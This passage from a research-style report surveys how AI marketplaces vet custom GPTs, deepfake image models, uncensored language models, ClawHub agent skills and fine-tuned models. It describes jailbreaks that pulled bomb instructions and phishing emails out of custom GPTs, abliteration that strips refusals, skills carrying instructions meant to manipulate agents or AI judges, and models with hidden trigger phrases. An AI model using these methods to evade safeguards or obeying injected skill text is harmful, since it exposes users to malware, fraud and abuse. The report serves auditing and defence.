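| GPT followed the rule | 14 | 292 | 306 |
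| Total | 362 | 326 | 688 |

GPT-4 also failed in 91% of the cases where the GPT failed (348 of 382). Customization raised the failure rate only from 52.6% to 55.5%. The researchers conclude that most violations come from the base model and that customization tends to amplify them. The table strongly supports the first claim, but the amplification looks small. Some of the 48 cases where the GPT and GPT-4 had different results are probably due to chance, since a model's answers vary between runs.

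However, a yes-or-no count can miss differences of degree. Several romantic GPTs adopted explicit romantic personas or advertised similar chatbots on outside websites, which the base models didn't do.

### Reading the listings of 755,297 GPTs

*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, covered far more of the store by reading listings. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, the team's software searched the store for 10,000 common English words, and it found 755,297 GPTs in total. Sending each one even a single message would have taken four to six years under the limits on the team's accounts.

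An AI model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested prompts against 11 forbidden scenarios, including fraud, malware and hate speech. Two researchers then checked the 3,166 high-scoring GPTs and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed. They found 2,051 misused GPTs across ten of the scenarios, or 0.27% of all GPTs collected. This probably undercounts even the GPTs that state their purpose, because the score cut-off missed 17% of the misused GPTs in a test sample.

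The label "misused" covers a wide range of GPTs. Many of the 544 in the fraud group rewrite AI-generated text to evade AI detectors, and one builder created 97 of these in four hours. Another such GPT had 300,000 interactions, roughly 40% of the total for all 2,051 GPTs. The economic harm group includes GPTs that give sports betting advice.

The team also sent the suggested prompts to 1,314 of the misused GPTs, producing 4,579 conversations. They divided these into 28,464 "flows", each a single message inside the system, such as a user's question or a call to an outside service.

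Many of the GPTs didn't deliver what they advertised. Those in the fraud group that used no tools answered 59% of the prompts, and those in the hate speech group answered 46%. The base model evidently still refused many requests after customization, but some builders got around its refusals. Because its instructions told it to play a character who could do anything, one GPT explained how to cross a border illegally, which GPT-4o refused to do. OpenAI could have found that trick by reading the instructions.

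### Why 0.27% and 58.7% can both be right

Shen and colleagues estimated how many of the GPTs they could find in the store openly advertise a forbidden use. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how many GPTs in three risky areas will give at least one forbidden answer. The document tool that wrote an essay counts as a violation in the second study but would not in the first. A GPT that advertises hacking but refuses every request would count only in the first.

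The two teams also applied different rules. Shen and colleagues' scenarios don't include romantic companionship or homework, which produced most of the failures among the 782 GPTs. Giving each GPT five chances to fail also raises the failure rate. If every GPT had a 16% chance of breaking a rule in any one answer, about 58% would do so at least once in five answers.

Both figures estimate prevalence. Neither shows what share of forbidden GPTs OpenAI's review missed, because nobody outside the company knows how many it rejected.

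OpenAI also responded very differently to the two teams' private reports. Shen and colleagues sent it a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence, OpenAI replied after five days and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

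Removing a GPT that advertises fraud is easy to justify, while removing one for something ChatGPT also does would achieve little. This may partly explain the difference in enforcement, but not why OpenAI was slow to act on GPTs that openly offered romance, which its rules plainly banned.

### Weak safeguards and bad intentions

A third study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), reported even more alarming percentages. Its random sample from an earlier collection of 349,000 GPTs included 14,904 that were still accessible. Its counts for each category imply that the percentages are based on about 4,650 of these.

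The researchers tried seven attacks on each custom GPT. A role-play designed to extract instructions for making explosives worked on 96.5% of them, and 91.2% wrote a phishing email in the name of a bank's security team. A prompt telling the GPTs to adopt a persona without ethical limits worked on only 6.0%. The researchers conclude that more than 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection.

These figures measure what a hostile user can get out of a GPT, not what its builder intended. The builder of a recipe assistant that writes a phishing email on request has probably never thought about phishing. Ogundoyin and colleagues explain this distinction, but then use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably because both kinds of GPT can serve unethical purposes. A reviewer has to distinguish them, because banning the builder makes sense only if the builder meant harm.

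One of the seven attacks got 92.9% of the GPTs to reveal their instructions. This mainly hurts builders who wanted to keep those instructions secret, and it could even help outside researchers check what a GPT is for.

The study also seems to contradict the finding that customization adds little. All eight OpenAI base models tested refused the phishing request that 91.2% of the GPTs fulfilled. If that comparison is sound, customization can badly weaken a model's safeguards. But the study reports only one result per base model for each attack, without matching each GPT to the model it ran on, a step Rodriguez and colleagues attempted. It's also possible that customization matters little for plain homework questions and much more for requests like the phishing one. The existing data aren't enough to tell, and the models tested are now several generations old.

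### Models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face

Models with changed weights take more work to test than GPTs because a researcher usually has to download and run each one. Studies of these models therefore rely even more on uploaders' descriptions.

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models there tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant that a model produced realistic images of a particular person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 models with the tag, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Most were small add-ons to a general image model. According to guidance on the site, 20 to 30 pictures were enough to train one, and a video tutorial advertised training in as little as 15 minutes. Some of the subjects were not celebrities, including one with fewer than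 10,000 Instagram followers.

The team also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models derived from two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They classified about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their counts measure what uploaders advertised rather than what each model can do. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The 0.2% figure probably understates how many people wanted the models for pornography, since uploaders had reason to avoid the word "nude".

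The main failure behind the 34,439 models was in Civitai's rules, not its review. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by keeping the sample pictures innocent. The paper's abstract describes the models as violating the hosts' terms, but the paper's closer reading of Civitai's policy finds that many of them did not.

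Civitai did better where its rule was clear. It banned realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models advertised for that purpose. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. However, a study of listings would miss uploaders who concealed such a purpose.

After pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. Users then moved many of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

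Hugging Face's rules were already stricter on paper. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, but none of the deepfake models they examined mentioned consent. The version of the policy summarized in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, last updated in May 2026, bans all sexual material involving minors and requires uploaders to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse before uploading. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face says it holds consent "as a core value" in cases the listed bans don't cover.

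Enforcement lagged behind these rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities. A simple text search would have found them, because their purpose was plain from their file names.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which let people try a model in a web browser without downloading it. In June 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics prompted nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces to make an AI-generated woman topless, and seven did, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' summary, *Unmoderated by Design*, reports that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, and none screened the user's request or picture, according to a letter to Hugging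 Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

Unlike the other studies, AI Forensics has some evidence of actual use. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The Spaces in the undressing test came from a general image-editing category, so their names alone might not have worried a reviewer. Because Hugging Face offers these models through its own website, it could require filters on them.

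### Language models without refusals

The makers of most language models train them to refuse certain requests. Other people can undo this by training the model further on data with all refusals removed. They can also use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

Three studies have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face: Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The studies report similar totals but count different things.

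| Study | How it found them | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Search terms, then an analysis of each model's listed ancestry and training data | Models without proper safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Keywords such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | Model pages that matched | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Keywords and known uploaders, then an AI classifier | Pages for models with refusals removed, repackaged copies and related datasets | 12,360 |

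The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with nearly 20 million downloads. Its maker released it without safeguards, so there were none to remove. Sokhansanj's keywords may have matched some models meant for harmless fiction.

The 10a Labs total includes 8,164 compressed copies of other models and 3,471 originals. The count of originals is the best available estimate of how many models people had deliberately stripped of refusals by March 2026. It is rough because no human checked the classifier's decisions and the search could miss models whose uploaders didn't advertise the change.

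According to 10a Labs, the number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards, by which time a tool called Heretic had reduced the work to a single command.

Two of the teams ran some of the models. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models, which answered 69% of them, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with about 80% of unsafe requests, while unmodified models complied with 19%. Labels such as "uncensored" are therefore fairly reliable.

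Modification raised compliance by about 60 percentage points in Sokhansanj's test, while customization raised the failure rate of GPTs by only three points in Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast makes sense. People who remove refusals are trying to weaken the model and can edit its weights, while most GPT builders didn't have that aim and could only give the model instructions.

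Removing a model's refusals doesn't prove a harmful purpose. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended models with refusals removed. Its classifier labelled 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

Hugging Face's position on these models is less clear than its position on sexual deepfakes. Lin and colleagues consider uploading these models a violation of its content policy, and say that Hugging Face intervenes only when users report a model. They found a "Not-For-All-Audience" label on 17% of the models and treat it as a judgment that the model broke the rules. But the labeled models remain available, so the label looks more like an age warning.

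WYSU (2026) points out that people can download the models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. After a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, one congressman had said such software was available on "kind of the black market".

### Three failures that need different remedies

The harmful models in these studies reached the public through three kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

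Some models state a harmful purpose openly in their name, description or instructions. Studies of listings are good at finding these models, and hosts can find them the same way. The remedy is a clear rule and software that checks the text of every submission before publication, with people deciding the unclear cases. Cost is not a good reason to skip these checks. Rodriguez and colleagues spent about $10 on AI services to write the requests and judge the answers for all 782 GPTs they tested, and checking a listing should cost less than holding a conversation.

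Builders will respond to vetting by changing the text of their listings. In July 2024 a GPT called "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared from the store, and within days its builder published "Vortex GPT". The number of openly harmful models could therefore fall just because builders have become more discreet.

Removing one GPT protects almost nobody if ChatGPT gives the same forbidden answer. To reduce harm inherited from the base model, the provider has to improve that model or filter the output of every model built on it. Releasing an improved version of a downloadable model doesn't change the copies people already have.

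A reviewer can identify harm inherited from a base model by giving it and the customized model the same requests, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. Studies of listings alone can't detect this. Suppose a base model fails 10 of 100 requests. A customized version that fails 12 has probably inherited most of its problems, but if it fails 60, its builder needs to explain why. Shen and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for finding GPTs designed for misuse.

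These studies are least able to detect concealed harm. Shen and colleagues found some by checking the web addresses in GPT listings against security services, which flagged 50 domains connected with 446 GPTs. One builder had published 21 GPTs, many of them promoting a trading platform, with a link that looked safe but redirected to a suspected phishing site. Another had 80 ordinary-sounding GPTs, such as a logo creator, linked to a site flagged for malware. People had used those 80 GPTs 139,435 times. However, the malware flag could be mistaken, and the GPTs themselves may have been harmless.

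This method works only if the builder lists a web address. Lin and colleagues traced models' ancestry, which can reveal that a model lacks safeguards even when its description doesn't say so, but only if the uploader names the base model or the training data. Rodriguez and colleagues based their requests on each GPT's description, so they would test a GPT with a false description on the wrong subject. None of these methods could reliably find a model with a secret trigger phrase.

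The small number of concealed cases found is therefore no evidence that they are rare. A host can see more than the listing, so it has a better chance of finding them than these researchers had. It should also test for harms that the description doesn't suggest.

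## What automated scanners catch in an AI marketplace

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills that extend OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands, change files and send messages. ClawHub's operator has published scan results for nearly every skill.

Most of these skills are only text, and about one in ten contains code. The agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access its user has given it. The security company Snyk (2026) reported that in early February 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill without a security review.

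### What the first audits counted

Koi, the company that investigated ShadyPanda, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Most posed as useful tools, such as video summarizers or cryptocurrency trackers, and told users to install a "prerequisite" that was really password-stealing malware. By 16 February the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, which was less than 8% of the total.

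Koi attributes 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. Without that campaign, 6 of 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.2%. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports 314 malicious skills from one publisher. The Windows program those skills told users to install has the same file fingerprint as the one in Koi's report, so the two companies probably counted many of the same skills. The 12% therefore reflects how many near-copies one group uploaded more than how many people were attacking the store.

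Other companies published very different rates. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory, skills.sh. Bitdefender's figure comes from *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, a later report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 12% |
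| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | Under 8% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 37% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by a person | 2% |
| Bitdefender, first weeks of the store | Not stated | Skills with a malicious payload | About 17% |

Snyk found 1,467 skills with a flaw of any kind, which its headline calls "malicious payloads". Some contained a password that an honest developer had forgotten to delete, and others read web pages that an attacker could have written. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills as malicious, but this is a minimum because they reviewed only hundreds by hand. The Hacker News reports that 7.1% of 3,984 skills expose credentials, a rate that matches one of the eight categories in Snyk's scan.

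Snyk reports that its detectors for critical flaws caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of 100 popular skills. The detection rate probably overstates their performance, because Snyk's own scanning helped select the skills that people then confirmed as malicious. Finding no false alarms among 100 skills is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a store with 10,000 non-malicious skills.

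### How ClawHub scans a skill

In February, OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, the multi-engine antivirus service. The system packed the skill into one archive, computed its fingerprint and looked for an existing analysis. If it found none, it uploaded the archive for analysis. A Google language model then summarized what the skill's instructions and any scripts would do. ClawHub approved skills that this analysis rated benign, put a warning on those rated suspicious and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. It also rescanned all active skills daily.

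Antivirus engines alone would have missed much of the February campaign. VirusTotal describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no engine flagged, because the archive contained almost no code. The harm was in its instructions, which told users to download and run a program from elsewhere. Several of VirusTotal's engines identified that program as malware.

By June 2026 the procedure had four parts:

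- **Malware reputation.** VirusTotal compares the files with known malware and checks web addresses against lists of dangerous sites.
- **Static rules.** A program searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files.
- **Analysis of instructions.** NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive access and differences between what a skill promises and what it does.
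- **Combined verdict.** ClawScan, which is an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, considers the three results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

OpenClaw gives two examples of what the third part is for. One skill claims to summarize a user's log files but also sends them to someone else. The other is well-meant but directs the agent to a tool that can erase a working system if the agent picks the wrong option. Neither is malware in the usual sense. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and don't block a skill by themselves.

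### Three scanners that rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared the three scanners' results for 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own tools. They had expected the scanners to flag mostly the same skills.

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

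These percentages make the disagreement look a little greater than it is, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, far more than VirusTotal (5,225) or the static rules (4,434). Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their overlap by this measure would have been only 16%, compared with the actual 9.4%. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

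SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged, but because it flagged 49% of all skills, about half would have matched by chance. After correcting for chance, the researchers found agreement scores between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The scanners therefore agree slightly more than chance would predict, but a flag from one does little to predict whether another will flag the same skill.

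Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different risks and are not deficient. Low overlap is consistent with that, but scanners that raised false alarms at random would also rarely agree. Telling the two explanations apart requires a set of skills that people have already judged, and the published data doesn't include one. The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) cites the paper as finding that several scanners and a judge work "better than relying on any single scanner". But the paper measured whether the scanners agreed, which can't establish whether any combination of them was right.

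There are better reasons to think that the scanners complement one another. An antivirus engine looks for known malware, so it can detect little in a skill that is mostly prose, as the "Yahoo Finance" case shows. ClawScan's documentation includes a sample scan of a skill that security researchers made as a test. Its stated purpose is to summarize a spreadsheet, but it also prints the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. Cisco's scanner rated the skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector flagged it for caution. The correct answer is known in this case, and a store using only Cisco's scanner would have had no warning.

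### Malicious code and risky instructions

The scanners' results also differ with ClawScan's final verdict. The table gives the share of skills that each scanner flagged within each group.

| | All skills | Rated clean | Rated suspicious | Rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skills | 67,453 | 41,743 | 25,504 | 206 |
| VirusTotal flagged | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static rules flagged | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
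| SkillSpector flagged | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| No scanner flagged | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour. They say the malicious group consists largely of skills with harmful code in their files, which antivirus engines are built to find. The suspicious group, they say, consists of skills that ask for too much access or don't fully disclose what they do, and finding those requires reading the instructions.

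The distinction is sensible, but the 6.8% is weak evidence for it. SkillSpector produced a result for only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, and it flagged all 14, so the data doesn't show that it overlooks malicious code. ClawHub may have blocked many of the other 192 before it started using SkillSpector, though the paper doesn't explain why their results are missing.

A "suspicious" verdict is much milder than it sounds. One skill that received it, a remote control for Roku television devices, was genuine and came from a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it accepted commands in ways that its description didn't properly disclose. Another skill, which copies the user's meeting notes to their computer, got a clean verdict despite a maximum risk score from SkillSpector, because it was open about handling private data.

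Some warnings are weak evidence that a skill is unacceptable. SkillSpector warned about data being sent elsewhere in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Many useful skills have to send data, for example to email a summary to the user. Warnings about dangerous code execution were stronger evidence, appearing for 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

A scanner can catch most harmful skills and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test of SkillSpector, run without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read all 276 serious findings. None was malicious and 269 were false alarms, including passages that quoted an attack in order to warn the agent about it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten harmful skills that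 they had planted, but ten is too few for a reliable rate, and they chose the tricks themselves.

### Why the verdicts are not ground truth

GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the ClawHub data, and its input included the scanners' results. If a warning from SkillSpector led it to rate a skill suspicious, the agreement between the two does not independently confirm that the skill was risky. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and describe the verdicts as provisional labels. People have verified some of the malicious skills, but the researchers have not released those judgments.

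Of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged, ClawScan rated 1,847 (35%) as clean. VirusTotal raised many false alarms, ClawScan missed many harmful skills, or both, and nobody can tell how many of each without human judgments. For the same reason, the 206 malicious verdicts don't establish that only 0.3% of the store was malicious. That share also isn't directly comparable to Koi's 12%, because ClawHub had removed many skills in the meantime and the two figures are based on different definitions.

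An operator still has to decide what to block when scanners disagree. If ClawHub had blocked every skill with at least one flag, it would have blocked more than half the skills in its store. If it had required all three flags, it would have blocked at most 14 of the 206 skills it rated malicious. A person or a model therefore has to judge the results. But an AI judge has to read text that attackers wrote, and Snyk found instructions meant to manipulate an AI agent in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills. Attackers could aim similar instructions at the judge, so it needs testing with known harmful skills as much as the scanners do.

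### What still got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after scanning had begun, and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked. Three delivered malware that steals data from the user's computer, and two exploited users' agents for the publisher's financial gain. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

The five skills show that scanning left gaps, but they are too few to suggest that the scanners were failing generally. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it checked, so we can't calculate a miss rate. Two of the five closely resembled the campaign that Koi had described in February, and a better scanner might have caught them. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed a third in March, so OpenClaw only had to act on that report, but people could still download the skill in mid-May.

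Rescanning also can't catch every later change. Snyk reports that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetch outside content and act on it when they run. Their publishers can change what the skills do without touching the files that ClawHub scans, much as voice-app developers could change their back ends. Attackers have also altered the files themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A daily rescan could catch the added code if the scanner recognizes it.

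None of ClawHub's three scanners fully tracks what an agent does when it uses a skill. Koc and colleagues suggest running skills in an isolated test environment and recording which tools the agent uses and where data goes. They consider this the most accurate method but too costly to apply easily to a whole store. A store could reserve it for skills with conflicting scan results, many users or access to money.

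The mix of scanners has continued to change. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector and VirusTotal alongside ClawScan's own analysis. Another version adds A.I.G, a Tencent scanner that checks instructions for vulnerabilities. The latest no longer lists VirusTotal and gives no reason for the change. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has lost the scanner that flagged most of the skills ClawHub rated malicious in May, and a "Pass" now depends on different checks than it did a few months ago.

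### Malware scans of model files

Model repositories also scan for malware. OpenClaw wrote in February 2026 that VirusTotal protects Hugging Face by comparing file fingerprints with its database of known threats. Fingerprints match only exact copies, so a newly trained model will not match anything in the database, even if the file is malicious.

A more thorough scan searches the file's contents for code, because some model formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can use such a file to steal passwords from a computer before anyone has used the model. Other formats, such as safetensors, avoid this by storing the weights as plain data.

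A file that contains no malicious code can still hold a harmful model. The weights of an uncensored model are numbers, like those of any other model, so they contain nothing an antivirus engine would flag. The same is true of a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a secret phrase.

Malware scanning protects the person who opens the file, but protecting the people who talk to the model requires other checks. For a configured chatbot, a platform can scan the instructions and attached text with a tool like SkillSpector. For a fine-tuned model, the platform has to test the model's behaviour and examine any training data the platform holds, perhaps with help from an AI agent that audits models.

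Platforms can show the limits of a clean result by publishing, next to each approval, which files and outside connections they scanned, which version of each tool they used, and whether anyone ran the skill or model. They can also refuse material that their tools can't inspect. For example, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, which A.I.G can't currently read.

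## Checks on fine-tuned models before release

When a customer fine-tunes a model on a provider's servers, the provider has more to examine than app reviewers usually do. It holds the complete training file, the finished model and the base model. Apple's reviewers have no harmless original to compare an app with. Microsoft and OpenAI use some of this evidence in their automatic checks. Researchers have since tried to learn more from it, using AI agents that investigate a model and methods that read its weights or internal activity.

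### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

Microsoft checks the training data before fine-tuning and the model afterward. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software searches the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If anything exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts, and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, the software simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of content in its answers. If the model produces harmful content above "an acceptable rate", Microsoft blocks its deployment. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail either check.

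OpenAI also screens training files. An error message quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on its developer forum, gives two possible reasons for rejecting a file: too many examples break OpenAI's policies, or the file is meant to produce a model whose answers would break them. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including threats, propaganda, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*.

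Neither company's documentation discloses the thresholds or the number of test prompts. A customer can't tell whether OpenAI would block a model that gives one harmful answer in ten or one in a thousand. There is a case for keeping the test prompts secret, since a dishonest customer could train a model to pass them. The documentation also doesn't report how often the checks catch models that the provider already knows to be harmful, and the risk of cheating doesn't justify withholding that.

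Microsoft records only whether it judged a model deployable. This protects customers' data, but Microsoft presumably can't look up later how close an approved model came to failing.

The lists of categories also leave gaps. Both companies look mainly for harmful content in individual answers, so a model that slants its policy advice towards one country's interests might never produce an answer that fails the checks. OpenAI tells customers to test for themselves whether a model suits its intended use. Its own tool for such tests was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends an outside tool, Promptfoo, instead.

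OpenAI will soon have few new fine-tuned models to check because it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Microsoft is still expanding its service, and in May 2026 it announced general availability, with restricted access, for reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 (Microsoft, 2026). This method scores a model's answers instead of giving it answers to copy, so the training data may contain less text to screen. Microsoft's safety page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the same checks apply to newer models.

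### Developers' complaints

Some developers complain that the checks block harmless work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that Microsoft had rejected training data because it contained violent content, which a classifier needed to learn from. Ayala's organization already had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models and asked whether the permission could extend to training. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can't modify the fine-tuning checks, which are separate from those filters.

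Other developers couldn't find out what was wrong with their data. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 mini and the GPT-4o models, although OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in it. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes much the same experience with OpenAI, and *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes it with Microsoft. These results don't prove that the rejections were wrong, because the public tool isn't the same as the fine-tuning check. The public tool also can't check for the second reason in OpenAI's error message, which concerns what the whole file would teach a model.

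In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another developer cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, and had to remove a few lines by hand because they mentioned politics.

The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* gives the clearest sign of a fault. A developer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same dataset and settings that had previously produced an acceptable model, but the new model failed OpenAI's safety tests. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

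These complaints are anecdotes and can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, which neither company publishes. Readers can't inspect the datasets, a developer with a harmful file could have written the same complaints, and people whose jobs go through have no reason to post.

### How harmless data weaken a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarizes experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples made both models answer most harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on several popular, harmless datasets also made the models answer more of these prompts, though the effect was smaller. A customer can therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and even a perfect screen for harmful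 data would miss this, so the provider has to test the fine-tuned model as well as screen the data.

Those tests give less stable results than a pass or a fail suggests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small downloadable models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of two general question-and-answer datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment, this gave them 150 checkpoints.

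The team then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used an AI judge to decide whether the model had fulfilled them. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in every case.

The further experiment helps explain why. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in both datasets, then trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage than training on the original human-written answers. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from new content or a new format, and little from the training procedure itself.

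The size of the effect varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests after one training run and 82% after another with the same data and settings, a difference of about 40 out of 440 requests. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models. One model refused to insult Asian students and criticized the person asking, but wrote the insult on another attempt.

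Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, also made a difference. Raising it increased the average share of unsafe requests that Llama fulfilled but had no clear effect on Mistral. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing a model at every setting its users can choose.

A single test can pass or block the wrong model by chance. Suppose a provider sends 100 prompts and blocks any model that gives more than five harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 8% of the time should fail, but it would pass about 18% of the time. The test would also wrongly block a model with a 4% rate about 21% of the time. If a customer retrained the worse model five times and each version had the same 18% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%.

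Using more prompts would reduce the effect of chance on each test, but separate training runs would still differ. Repeated testing can justify approving a particular model but not the dataset it was trained on, because other models trained on the same data may be less safe.

This also applies to the checkpoints that OpenAI saves from the last three passes of each training job, which customers can use as separate models. OpenAI's guide doesn't say whether it tests each one separately. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued, so a test of only the final version would usually cover the most harmful one, though some seeds and settings could produce exceptions.

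A count of fulfilled requests also doesn't show how harmful the answers are. When a user asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, one model wrote a bland sentence about the economy and the other wrote a string of abuse. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request, but a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the first answer 0.04 and the second 0.90.

OpenAI's service did better than the two downloadable models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same datasets, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than it had before fine-tuning. They see this as an encouraging sign that OpenAI has built safeguards into its service, though they couldn't tell whether these operate during training or when the model is in use. Partway through the tests, OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test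 questions asked for political persuasion. The team dropped those questions and continued.

### An AI auditor with the data and both models

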